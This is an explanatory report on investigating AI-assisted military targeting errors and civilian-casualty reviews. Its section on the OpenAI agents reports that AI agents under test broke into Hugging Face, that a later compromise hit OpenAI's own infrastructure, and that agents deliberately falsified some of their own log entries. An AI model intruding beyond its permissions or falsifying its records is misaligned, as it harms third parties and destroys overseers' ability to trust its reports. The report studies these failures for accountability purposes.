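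The official record does not support most of this. A crew member typed the F-14 label onto the large display after the identification sailor's announcement. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Fogarty concluded that the system "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The officer who advised the captain had the correct altitude on his console, but testified that he had "reacted to people", shipmates he knew to be reliable, and not to the data.

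*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the same case as the opposite error, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. This account fits the altitude data better, but it too credits Aegis with a judgement the system could not make. Aegis had a civilian-type code and a climbing track, and Fogarty noted that military aircraft can transmit the same type of code.

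Crootof's argument about interfaces is better supported. The large display could not show altitude in real time, so the captain depended on shouted reports. The device that read the codes did not follow the aircraft its operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both. A person had entered the F-14 label, but once it was on a shared screen, it also carried more authority than one sailor's guess would have.

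Fogarty had reasons to be lenient about the equipment. He was a CENTCOM officer investigating a ship under CENTCOM's command, and this was one of the first times Aegis had been used in combat. Ding traces the shootdown to choices made in developing the software, and a system can work exactly as designed and still be badly designed. But the dispute is about how to interpret the data, and people can still argue about it after 38 years because the Navy kept the tapes and published what was on them.

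### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In the British case, at least, the software did make the misidentification. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. Automation bias describes these losses more naturally than it describes the Vincennes, but not completely. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley traced both losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Ding again looks further back, to how the Army and its contractors developed the software.

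An investigator who concludes that the operator trusted the machine too much may stop there and fail to ask why the software's categories were broad enough to include a friendly jet, what the crew had learned about its errors, or how many seconds they had to decide.

Sometimes investigators must first work out which weapon fired. Friendly fire brought down American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Anyone allowed to see the launch records of the battery and the jet should be able to settle this quickly.

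### The replay test

Investigators can run a replay test to find out what would have happened under different conditions, which records alone don't show. They run the recorded inputs through the same version of the software, then change one thing and see whether the result changes. The procedure has six steps.

1. Copy the software, its settings and the data as they stood at the time, onto a separate machine.
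2. Decide in advance what counts as the same result, for example that the building appears among the day's top 100 targets.
3. Run everything unchanged, many times.
4. Correct the suspect input, leave the rest alone, and run it again the same number of times.
5. Restore the original input, take away the AI's contribution, and give the files to analysts who do not know which building is at issue.
6. Show the original screen, and a version without the AI's score, to comparable officers, and record what they check before deciding.

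Suppose a missile has destroyed a clinic that a targeting database still listed as an arms depot.

| Replay | What investigators change | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The software nominates the building in 188 of 200 runs (94%) |
| B | The record now says "clinic" | The software nominates it in 6 of 200 runs (3%) |
| C | The old record stays, but the AI ranking goes | 9 of 10 analysts nominate it |
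| D | Officers review the building with and without the AI's score | With the score, 4 of 20 open the latest photograph; without it, 13 of 20 do |

Replay A checks that the investigators have rebuilt the right system. If the software had nominated the clinic in only 3 of 200 runs, they would probably be missing an input or have the wrong version. Runs differ because some models, especially language models, choose among likely answers partly at random. If the software nominates the clinic in a share *p* of *n* runs, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 94% of 200 runs, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between roughly 91% and 97%. With only 20 runs, it would be about 10 points. The 94% measures how consistently the software nominates the clinic on these inputs, not the probability that the AI caused the strike.

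Replay B tests the effect of the faulty record. Correcting one field cuts nominations from 94% to 3% of runs, so without the error the software would almost certainly have passed over the clinic. Investigators also need to explain the six runs in which the software still nominated it. Perhaps the clinic stands close to a real depot, much as the Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). When correcting the record, investigators must use only what a careful analyst could have known on the day.

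In Replay C, people with the same bad record made the same mistake, which shows that the AI's ranking was not necessary for the nomination. If only one analyst in ten had picked the building, the replay would have shown that the ranking was necessary. The software is still part of what happened, because it put the building on the list on the day, even though people might have done the same without it.

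Investigators also need to explain why someone approved the strike after the building was nominated. In replay D, 4 of the 20 officers who saw a high score opened the photograph that would have shown them a clinic, compared with 13 of the 20 in the other group. This difference is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain with groups this small. So the data were wrong and the AI also contributed. The stale record explains why the building was proposed, and the score helps explain why nobody caught the mistake.

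Crootof argues that blaming the technology for Minab would be a mistake, and that the Pentagon should overhaul how it chooses targets. The example partly supports her, since the database is the first thing to fix. A replay would also show the Pentagon where to start the overhaul. If investigators had stopped at B, the military would correct its records but keep a display that discourages checking, and the next error in the records would reach an officer the same way.

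Analysts and officers who know the test is part of an inquiry will take more care than they would in a war, so investigators should recruit them from another command, mix the building in with dozens of others and impose the original time limits. If the software consulted live sources during the operation, the replay must use the stored answers, because those sources may well show by now that the building was a clinic and that it was bombed.

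### Minutes per target

The time limit for replay D should come from the logs. Where investigators do not have them yet, a simple division gives a first estimate:

minutes per target = review teams at work × minutes available ÷ number of targets

Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of operations. A single team working without a break would have had 69 seconds for each target. The military has not published the number of teams, but 20 teams working in parallel around the clock would have had 23 minutes for each target. At the reported ambition of 1,000 targets an hour, those 20 teams would have 72 seconds for each target, and the military would need about 380 teams working at once to give each target 23 minutes.

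This is an average, so investigators can learn little from it about any one target. Staff had reviewed many of the 5,000 before the war, and they surely spent an hour on some targets and only moments on others. Investigators can use the figure to check official statements. If a commander testifies that officers examined every target thoroughly, they can ask how many officers there were.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. The captain of the Vincennes knew of the approaching aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers and exceptions. Five seconds might be enough to stop a weapon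 that has locked on to a bus, but not to check a building's history.

### What experiments say about automation bias

Experiments suggest that people sometimes simply trust the computer, but less uniformly than the phrase "automation bias" implies. After an incident involving AI, many people will still assume that the officer did so.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest study in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. After a first answer, most participants received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

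Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had also been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all these trials, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was well tested.

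Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, the opposite bias. That figure may be too high. They say they analyzed only cases where the AI had contradicted the participant, but their total of 1,592 trials appears to include every easy round with AI advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45% of those rounds, there would be about 1,580 such trials. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. This problem affects the finding on wrong advice less, because switching to a wrong answer is a mistake however the rounds are counted.

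Cadets in a classroom also differ from officers in a targeting cell. They volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and they answered three years after the public sample, when AI was much more familiar. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. These may be the more common danger in targeting, where an officer might reasonably assume from the lack of a warning that someone has checked for schools.

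An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An officer using a military system could do the same, examining less of the evidence while sincerely believing he had made up his own mind. If he testified that he did not rely on the AI, he would be honest, but investigators would learn little about how it affected his decision.

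So investigators should not assume automation bias without evidence. The click log can show whether the officer opened the imagery and how often that shift rejected the software's proposals. A very low rejection rate may mean that the proposals were good or that nobody was checking them. Investigators can find out which by running a replay with some deliberately wrong targets mixed in. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures.

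### How outsiders examined OpenAI's agents

No military has let outsiders examine the records of a targeting AI and publish their methods. The closest civilian example is an August 2026 investigation of AI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their access and its limits in unusual detail.

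The three investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the quality of the company's response. METR took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing to analyse the data.

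The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which log what individual agents did and reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion. The team reported this limitation, and on the last visit received a second set of nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler and broader rule. Without duplicates, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

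They then tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Military investigators could use the same method by taking a random sample of strikes from the launch records and checking whether each has a matching entry in the targeting system's log.

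The records still had defects. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. About 7% of transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, in what looked like small experiments. If a modern AI agent was able to write to its log, an investigator cannot assume, as Fogarty could with his tapes, that the log is reliable.

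The team also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the break-in. The team warned that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing.

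The investigators could not access the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented any replay test on the model that mattered most.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, the company had cut nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting choices. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that American transport-accident investigators have. The criticism is fair, although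 the reader could make it only because the team disclosed the terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had limited the dates.

METR had already called in July for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

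### When the software, the supplier or the log is missing

Random variation in a model's output is the easiest obstacle to overcome. If investigators replay a case with nothing changed and the system nominates the building in 30% of runs, they have learned that the officer saw only one of several outputs the software could easily have given. This can be worse for the military than a consistent error, because it means that a family's survival depended largely on chance.

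If the version of the AI that was used has been deleted, investigators can use the nearest surviving one, provided they first test how well it stands in for the original. They could run it on the inputs for several hundred other targets from the same day whose original outputs survive, and count how often the outputs match. If they almost always match, replaying the disputed target is good evidence of what the original did, though not proof. If they often differ, the replay shows only what a similar system might have done, and investigators should say so in their findings.

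Suppliers have commercial secrets, above all the model and its training data. That is a reason to keep such material out of a public report, but not to withhold it from investigators with security clearance. A company unwilling to hand over its model can run the tests on its own machines while investigators choose the inputs and watch, but investigators then have to trust that the company has loaded the right version. They could check this if the company had deposited a sealed copy with the government on the day the system went into service.

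Governments need to write these duties into the contract, because they have less bargaining power once something has gone wrong. Crootof notes that American military contractors are indemnified against product liability, while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Contractors therefore have less to fear from a lawsuit than a carmaker would, but also less reason to look for faults in their own products. Relations between a government and its contractor can also break down. Crootof describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic's model a supply-chain risk after the company warned that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The duty to assist investigators should therefore continue after the contract ends.

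One system may include components from several suppliers. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, one of the models inside Maven, generated 2,000 of the 5,000 targets in those first 96 hours. xAI, Anthropic and Palantir could each plausibly blame the others. Investigators would need every supplier's cooperation to replay the whole chain, swapping out one component at a time.

If nobody kept the logs, investigators cannot replay what the system did. They can still piece together part of the sequence from chat messages, radio recordings, database backups, missile launch times and strike orders, and by interviewing staff before they compare notes. They may be able to establish that the record was wrong and that the software had access to it, but probably not what the officer saw. They should then state that the AI's role is unknown and name whoever was responsible for keeping the logs. This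 is different from reporting "no evidence that AI was involved", which investigators could say after nearly any strike without logs, whether or not AI was involved.

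## What do military reviews of civilian casualties find, and why are they doubted?

Logs and replay tests help only if an investigator asks for them. When a US strike is reported to have killed civilians, the first investigators usually work for the command whose forces carried it out, and often nobody else sees the secret files. Their reviews can be frank and detailed, but in the best-known recent American cases, the military examined a strike closely only after aid workers or journalists forced it to.

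### How a report becomes a finding

The Department of War (a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025) published its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 in August 2026. The report describes a review procedure in which a case can pass through seven steps.

1. A report arrives from a unit, a journalist, an aid group, social media or a command's public web form. It needs a date, a time and a place, some sign of harm, and some sign that US forces caused it.
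2. An assessment cell at the regional command, or a unit that the command picks, searches the military's records for operations near that place and time. If it finds none, it may recommend closing the case.
3. If there is a match, officers who had no direct part in the strike assess whether it "more likely than not" harmed civilians.
4. The commander or a delegate approves the assessment, returns it with guidance, gives it to another unit, or orders an investigation.
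5. In a command investigation, an officer gathers evidence under the rules of his service, such as Army Regulation 15-6. Commanders may order one when the assessment leaves questions open, when they suspect misconduct, or when the case is complex or significant.
6. A military lawyer checks that the evidence supports the findings. The commander who ordered the investigation then accepts, changes or rejects them.
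7. The Pentagon lists the cases it accepts in its annual report to Congress. The command may also publish the investigation, or stay silent.

"More likely than not" is a low standard of proof, which is how sure an investigator must be before stating a finding. The Pentagon considers it met if there is some reason to believe that a US strike harmed civilians and no greater reason to believe that it did not. A small number of confirmed cases therefore probably reflects the evidence assessors gathered more than the proof they required.

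Some cases end at step 2. Suppose an aid group reports that a strike killed a family at dusk, but the bomb actually fell on the next village two hours later. The cell is supposed to search within a reasonable margin around the reported time and place. If it sets the margin too narrowly, it may close the case before anyone has watched the video.

The public may learn very little even when the military confirms civilian deaths. By the Pentagon's count, US operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). All 153 died in three air strikes on Yemen in April 2025. The annual report gives each strike one paragraph of fewer than 100 words, and the three are almost identical. In each, the Pentagon gives the toll and says that "a significant amount of reliable information" was available, but that the unit involved did not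 visit the site or interview witnesses because the area was contested. None explains why so many civilians were there, whether planners expected them, or whether software helped to choose the target.

The report's paragraph on Saada, where bombs hit a migrant detention centre, also contradicts its table. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the paragraph lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The annual total of 153 is correct only if the table is. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for war-crimes investigations of that strike and the one on Ras Isa port, which killed 80 people, and noted that 18 other incidents were still open.

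### The 2022 plan and what is left of it

In August 2022, the Pentagon tried to improve its handling of civilian harm by adopting the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, after what Just Security called "damning media reporting on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria". The plan created assessment cells, teams to tell commanders about civilian life around their targets, and "red teams" to challenge a target's identification before a strike. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect the lessons. A coalition of aid and human-rights groups had asked for further measures, including site visits, interviews with survivors, and a review of old cases that the military might have wrongly dismissed (InterAction, 2022).

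The Department of Defense followed in December 2023 with a binding instruction, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which standardized the assessment procedure across all commands. Two of its provisions matter particularly for AI. Commands must assess possible civilian harm "regardless of sensitivity or security protections", including harm from strikes that secret software proposed. Assessors must also identify and document the causes of the harm, as well as the number of victims. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts, according to the Stimson Center (2024).

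Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders how far to cut the civilian-protection programme. According to the ProPublica investigation *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Defense One, 2026), nine chose the mildest cuts on offer and two asked for none. CENTCOM warned that losing its team would increase the risk of "target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership, however, wanted to abolish the programme. Hegseth never announced a decision, but most of the programme disappeared.

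| Part of the programme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the Pentagon | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| CENTCOM's team | 16 (it said it needed at least nine) | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Shared casualty database | Due to open on 1 October 2025 | The Army stopped paying for it |
| Senior steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | None after December 2024 |

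The figures for the centre come from Turse (2026), *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, which also reported that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may help nine people get through more files, but fewer people are left to notice if it misses a contradictory witness statement.

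Parts of the programme that Congress wrote into law still apply. One statute requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy with uniform ways of recording and investigating allegations, and a senior official to oversee compliance. A second statute requires it to run the centre. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the second statute, but a summary that PolicyRisk updated in September 2026 still lists the centre's duties, including a casualty database.

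In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to carry out its own policy fully and might be breaking the law. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that it had complied by naming the senior official and keeping the centre open with full-time staff, and he refused to draw up a plan for compliance. The watchdog answered that the law gives the official and the centre specific tasks, and that having them in place does not complete those tasks. The watchdog's reading is better because the statute lists nine purposes for the centre, so keeping it open and staffed is plainly not enough.

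The loss of the database had practical effects. According to The Intercept (2026), on the day the watchdog's report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the US had no means to confirm reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. By contrast, *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments*, by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, found major improvements in Dutch policy in 2025. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed that Hegseth restart the programme with 70 full-time staff.

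### Three strikes that outsiders reopened

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people at the hospital, which was run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The US military first said the strike may have caused "collateral damage" to a medical facility near its target. MSF replied that the aircraft had repeatedly hit the main hospital building, that MSF had sent US forces the hospital's coordinates days earlier, and that its staff had phoned the military during the attack. Within days the American commander in Afghanistan accepted that his forces had struck the hospital by mistake.

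He then appointed generals from outside his command to investigate. They interviewed more than 65 people, including hospital staff, and inspected the site. They found that the gunship had left without the list of protected sites, and that it had moved away from the city to avoid a suspected missile. The move threw off its targeting system, which then pointed the crew to an empty field. Their target was a government compound that the Taliban had seized. The crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description of it and picked the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the right compound, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. Only someone with access to the aircraft's data could have learned that the crew had ignored the system's corrected reading.

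In a redacted report published in April 2016, the military acknowledged breaches of the rules of engagement and the laws of war but did not consider them a war crime, because the crew had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands or removal from command. Nobody faced a court martial, and the independent international inquiry that MSF wanted never took place.

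Outside evidence overturned the official account of a drone strike in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota it had followed for about eight hours. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped an Islamic State car bomb, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the New York Times used security-camera footage and interviews with relatives and colleagues to show that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading water containers. A week later CENTCOM admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

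The Air Force's inspector general, who had not been involved in the strike, then reviewed it with full access to the secret material. In November 2021 he reported finding errors but no violation of law. He blamed poor communication between teams and confirmation bias, people's habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believe. He also said that the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss in real time. His full report stayed classified. In December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone. CENTCOM's own first investigation became public only in January 2023, when the New York Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages through a lawsuit. They showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, while the public statements remained confident for more than two weeks.

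The third strike took place near Baghuz, in eastern Syria, on 18 March 2019, as US-backed forces closed in on the last Islamic State camp. American jets dropped three bombs on a crowd. A military lawyer reported a possible war crime, but the public heard nothing until the New York Times described the strike and the stalled inquiries into it in November 2021. CENTCOM then acknowledged about 80 deaths. It counted 16 of the dead as fighters and four as civilians, and said it could not determine the status of the rest.

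The defence secretary ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, who by then led US Army Forces Command. He was only partly an outsider, because he had been CENTCOM's chief of staff and had commanded its Army component until early 2019. In May 2022 the Pentagon published a short summary and kept the full report secret. Garrett counted 56 dead: 52 fighters, one of them a child, and four civilians. He criticised late and incomplete reporting but found no violation of the laws of war, and nobody was punished. Press coverage had prompted this second review, but the review did not change the number of civilians the military admitted to killing.

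Outsiders had the most influence where they could reach the site and the survivors. MSF's staff were inside the hospital, and reporters in Kabul could interview Ahmadi's family and employer. At Baghuz, journalists obtained leaked documents and insiders' testimony, but they had no independent list of the dead to compare with the general's count. Minab falls in between, since outsiders have plenty of images but very little access to the survivors.

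### What hundreds of files show

Notorious strikes get unusual attention, so larger samples are a better guide to routine practice. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined 228 US military investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators visited the site in only about 16% of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in about a fifth. These were full investigations, so the military's quicker assessments probably included site visits and witness interviews even less often.

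*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Azmat Khan's December 2021 investigation for The New York Times, drew on 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper obtained them through records requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Its assessors had visited a site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary measure. Misidentified targets accounted for 17% of the incidents but nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Khan's team also visited more than 100 of the sites and found deaths that the military had missed or denied.

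Neither sample was random, because the military decided which files to hand over and the newspaper chose which places to visit. But selection bias could hardly explain finding only one site visit in 1,311 files. Airwars describes one declassified file about a January 2017 strike in a densely populated part of Mosul that killed at least 15 civilians, four of them reportedly children. The assessors copied into the file a newspaper interview with a survivor, who asked how the military could make such a mistake with so much technology, but they did not recommend an investigation.

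For the war against Islamic State as a whole, the US-led coalition has admitted killing about 1,400 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,000, mostly from local reports. Airwars' method can count the same person twice or include deaths that another air force caused. The Pentagon's method misses deaths that nobody on the ground managed to report. The true number is probably somewhere between the two.

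Outside groups disagree with the Pentagon, and with each other, about how many civilians US strikes have killed in Yemen. Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* reports that Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the 52-day campaign of 2025, almost as many as in the previous 23 years of US action there. Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) gives a count by the Yemeni group Mwatana of 213 deaths in 46 incidents over a longer period, from December 2023 to May 2025. If Mwatana's figure for the three strikes the Pentagon has acknowledged is close to the Pentagon's 153, the other 43 incidents killed only about 60 people. The military would then have recognised the large disasters but missed the many strikes that killed one or two people, which rarely make the news. The Pentagon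 is still assessing 15 of the Yemen reports, so its count may rise.

The military sometimes revises its conclusions. In the 2025 report, it accepted a third death, a teenage boy's, from an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia. Civil-society groups had sent new information, and assessors re-examined the strike video with new methods and interviewed more people. After a review that included witness interviews and site visits, the military also accepted that a 2018 ground operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, had killed eight civilians. Families in both cases waited about seven years for an answer.

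### Israel's separate fact-finders

Israel keeps its first review further from the units involved than the United States does. In 2014 its General Staff set up the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, whose officers come from outside the chain of command under review. They collect material on suspicious incidents and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

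The mechanism can work quickly. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones struck three cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven workers from the food charity World Central Kitchen. The army published its main findings four days later. It found that the drone operators had believed gunmen were in the cars and had not received the convoy's approved route, and that the second and third strikes broke the army's own rules. The army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders, including the head of its Southern Command. Australia, which had lost a citizen, sent Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to check the inquiry. He questioned the investigators, watched the drone video without sound, and judged the inquiry timely and mostly sufficient. World Central Kitchen, however, called for an independent commission, arguing that the army could not credibly investigate itself.

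Six of the seven victims were foreigners, and several friendly governments demanded answers. Most cases end differently. In August 2025, Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, reviewed 52 cases since October 2023 in which the army had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged wrongdoing by its forces. One led to a prison sentence and five more to a finding of violations or errors. The army closed seven without finding fault, and the other 39 had no reported outcome. The group found its cases in English-language news reports, so it may have missed outcomes that got little coverage, and some of the 39 will eventually be resolved.

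Israel has said little about how its targeting software affects such cases. In November 2023 the army said on its website that a system called the Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army answered that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The dispute is partly over words, because a database that scores people would still be a decision-support system. The mechanism could settle the matter for any single strike by checking what the analyst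 saw and for how long, but the army has published no assessment that does this.

### When the dead are American soldiers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. US Army Central, part of CENTCOM, investigated. By early August the Army had reportedly shared its initial findings with the soldiers' families, and Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) was pressing CENTCOM's commander to publish them. The full document, nearly 400 pages and heavily redacted, emerged in late November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. It defends the Army's conduct against criticism from the families.

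An earlier attack killed three soldiers at the Tower 22 base in Jordan in January 2024. The Army's file on it was even longer, at more than 4,500 pages, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The Army withheld more than half of the file and redacted much of the rest, but gave the families a separate summary.

| Incident | Dead | What relatives or the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | 6 US soldiers | Findings shared with families; nearly 400 redacted pages |
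| Tower 22, 2024 | 3 US soldiers | A summary for families; under half of 4,500 pages |
| Three Yemen strikes, 2025 | 153 civilians | Three paragraphs |
| Minab, 2026 | At least 155 people, mostly children | Nothing |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because investigators could walk around an American base and question every survivor, which they could not do in Saada, and because an army, as an employer, owes its soldiers' families an explanation. But secrecy cannot explain the difference. The Kuwait file must have covered air defences, warning times and the layout of a base in a war zone, all of which would be useful to an enemy, and the Army still released some of it. A redacted report on an old target record would reveal less sensitive information.

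The Kuwait case also shows that publishing a long document does not make people believe it. The families had the support of lawmakers and national television, but the Army still judged its own conduct.

### Access, speed and who signs the report

The Pentagon argues that its assessors have evidence outsiders lack, including planning files, intelligence and strike video, while a charity may rely on press reports that are incomplete or wrong. The Kunduz case supports this, because no outsider could have found that the gunship's system had realigned itself. So does a case in which Israel needed only four days to investigate because its investigators could question the drone crew at once. Military investigators also know what a no-strike list is and how a strike cell works, which a civilian judge would have to learn.

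The reviews can save lives too. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. It also found that special-operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. The study would have been impossible without the military's own files. The commanders who resisted the cuts in 2025 made the same argument, which counts against the idea that officers only want to hide their mistakes.

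Critics doubt these reviews because commands investigate their own strikes. Even an assessor who had no part in the strike may depend for promotion on the general who approves the report. That general may have set the tempo of the operation, chosen the software and defended the strike in public. The general can also return an assessment "with additional guidance", and outsiders cannot learn whether he asked for better evidence or a more favorable finding. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found CENTCOM's casualty paperwork so inconsistent that the command could not show whether its units had followed policy.

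Much of this objection is compatible with the military's argument. Investigators need the video and logs quickly, but the responsible commander does not have to approve their findings. Changing who approves the findings would not be enough, however. Garrett reviewed Baghuz from another command with full access, and the result still satisfied few critics. His past in CENTCOM was one weakness, but the Pentagon also published too little of his reasoning for outsiders to check it.

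Another weakness, which AI makes more serious, is that assessors judge separately whether each strike killed civilians. Suppose a recognition model mistakes water tanks for rocket launchers and contributes to five small strikes in three countries. Three commands might each confirm a death or two, blame a misidentification and close the file. Someone could see the pattern only by comparing all five records, and only if each noted what the software had shown. The casualty database might have let reviewers make that comparison, but the Army stopped paying for it before it opened.

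## What can inspectors general and intelligence overseers do with full access to secrets?

An inspector general is a government official with legal powers to investigate a department or agency, including its secret work. Unlike casualty assessors, who report to the command whose forces carried out the strike, inspectors general are outside the chain of command they investigate. Several democracies also have standing overseers who inspect the intelligence services year after year. These officials can usually read intercepts, target files and software logs that victims never see, so in principle they could establish what a decision-support system showed its users. What they can achieve depends on who can dismiss them, who can stop their investigations and how much they may publish.

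### The American inspectors general

Congress created the modern inspectors general in 1978. The president nominates the Pentagon's inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee, who cannot be an active or reserve member of the armed forces. The office has a general counsel who works only for the inspector general, so investigators don't have to ask the department's lawyers what they may see.

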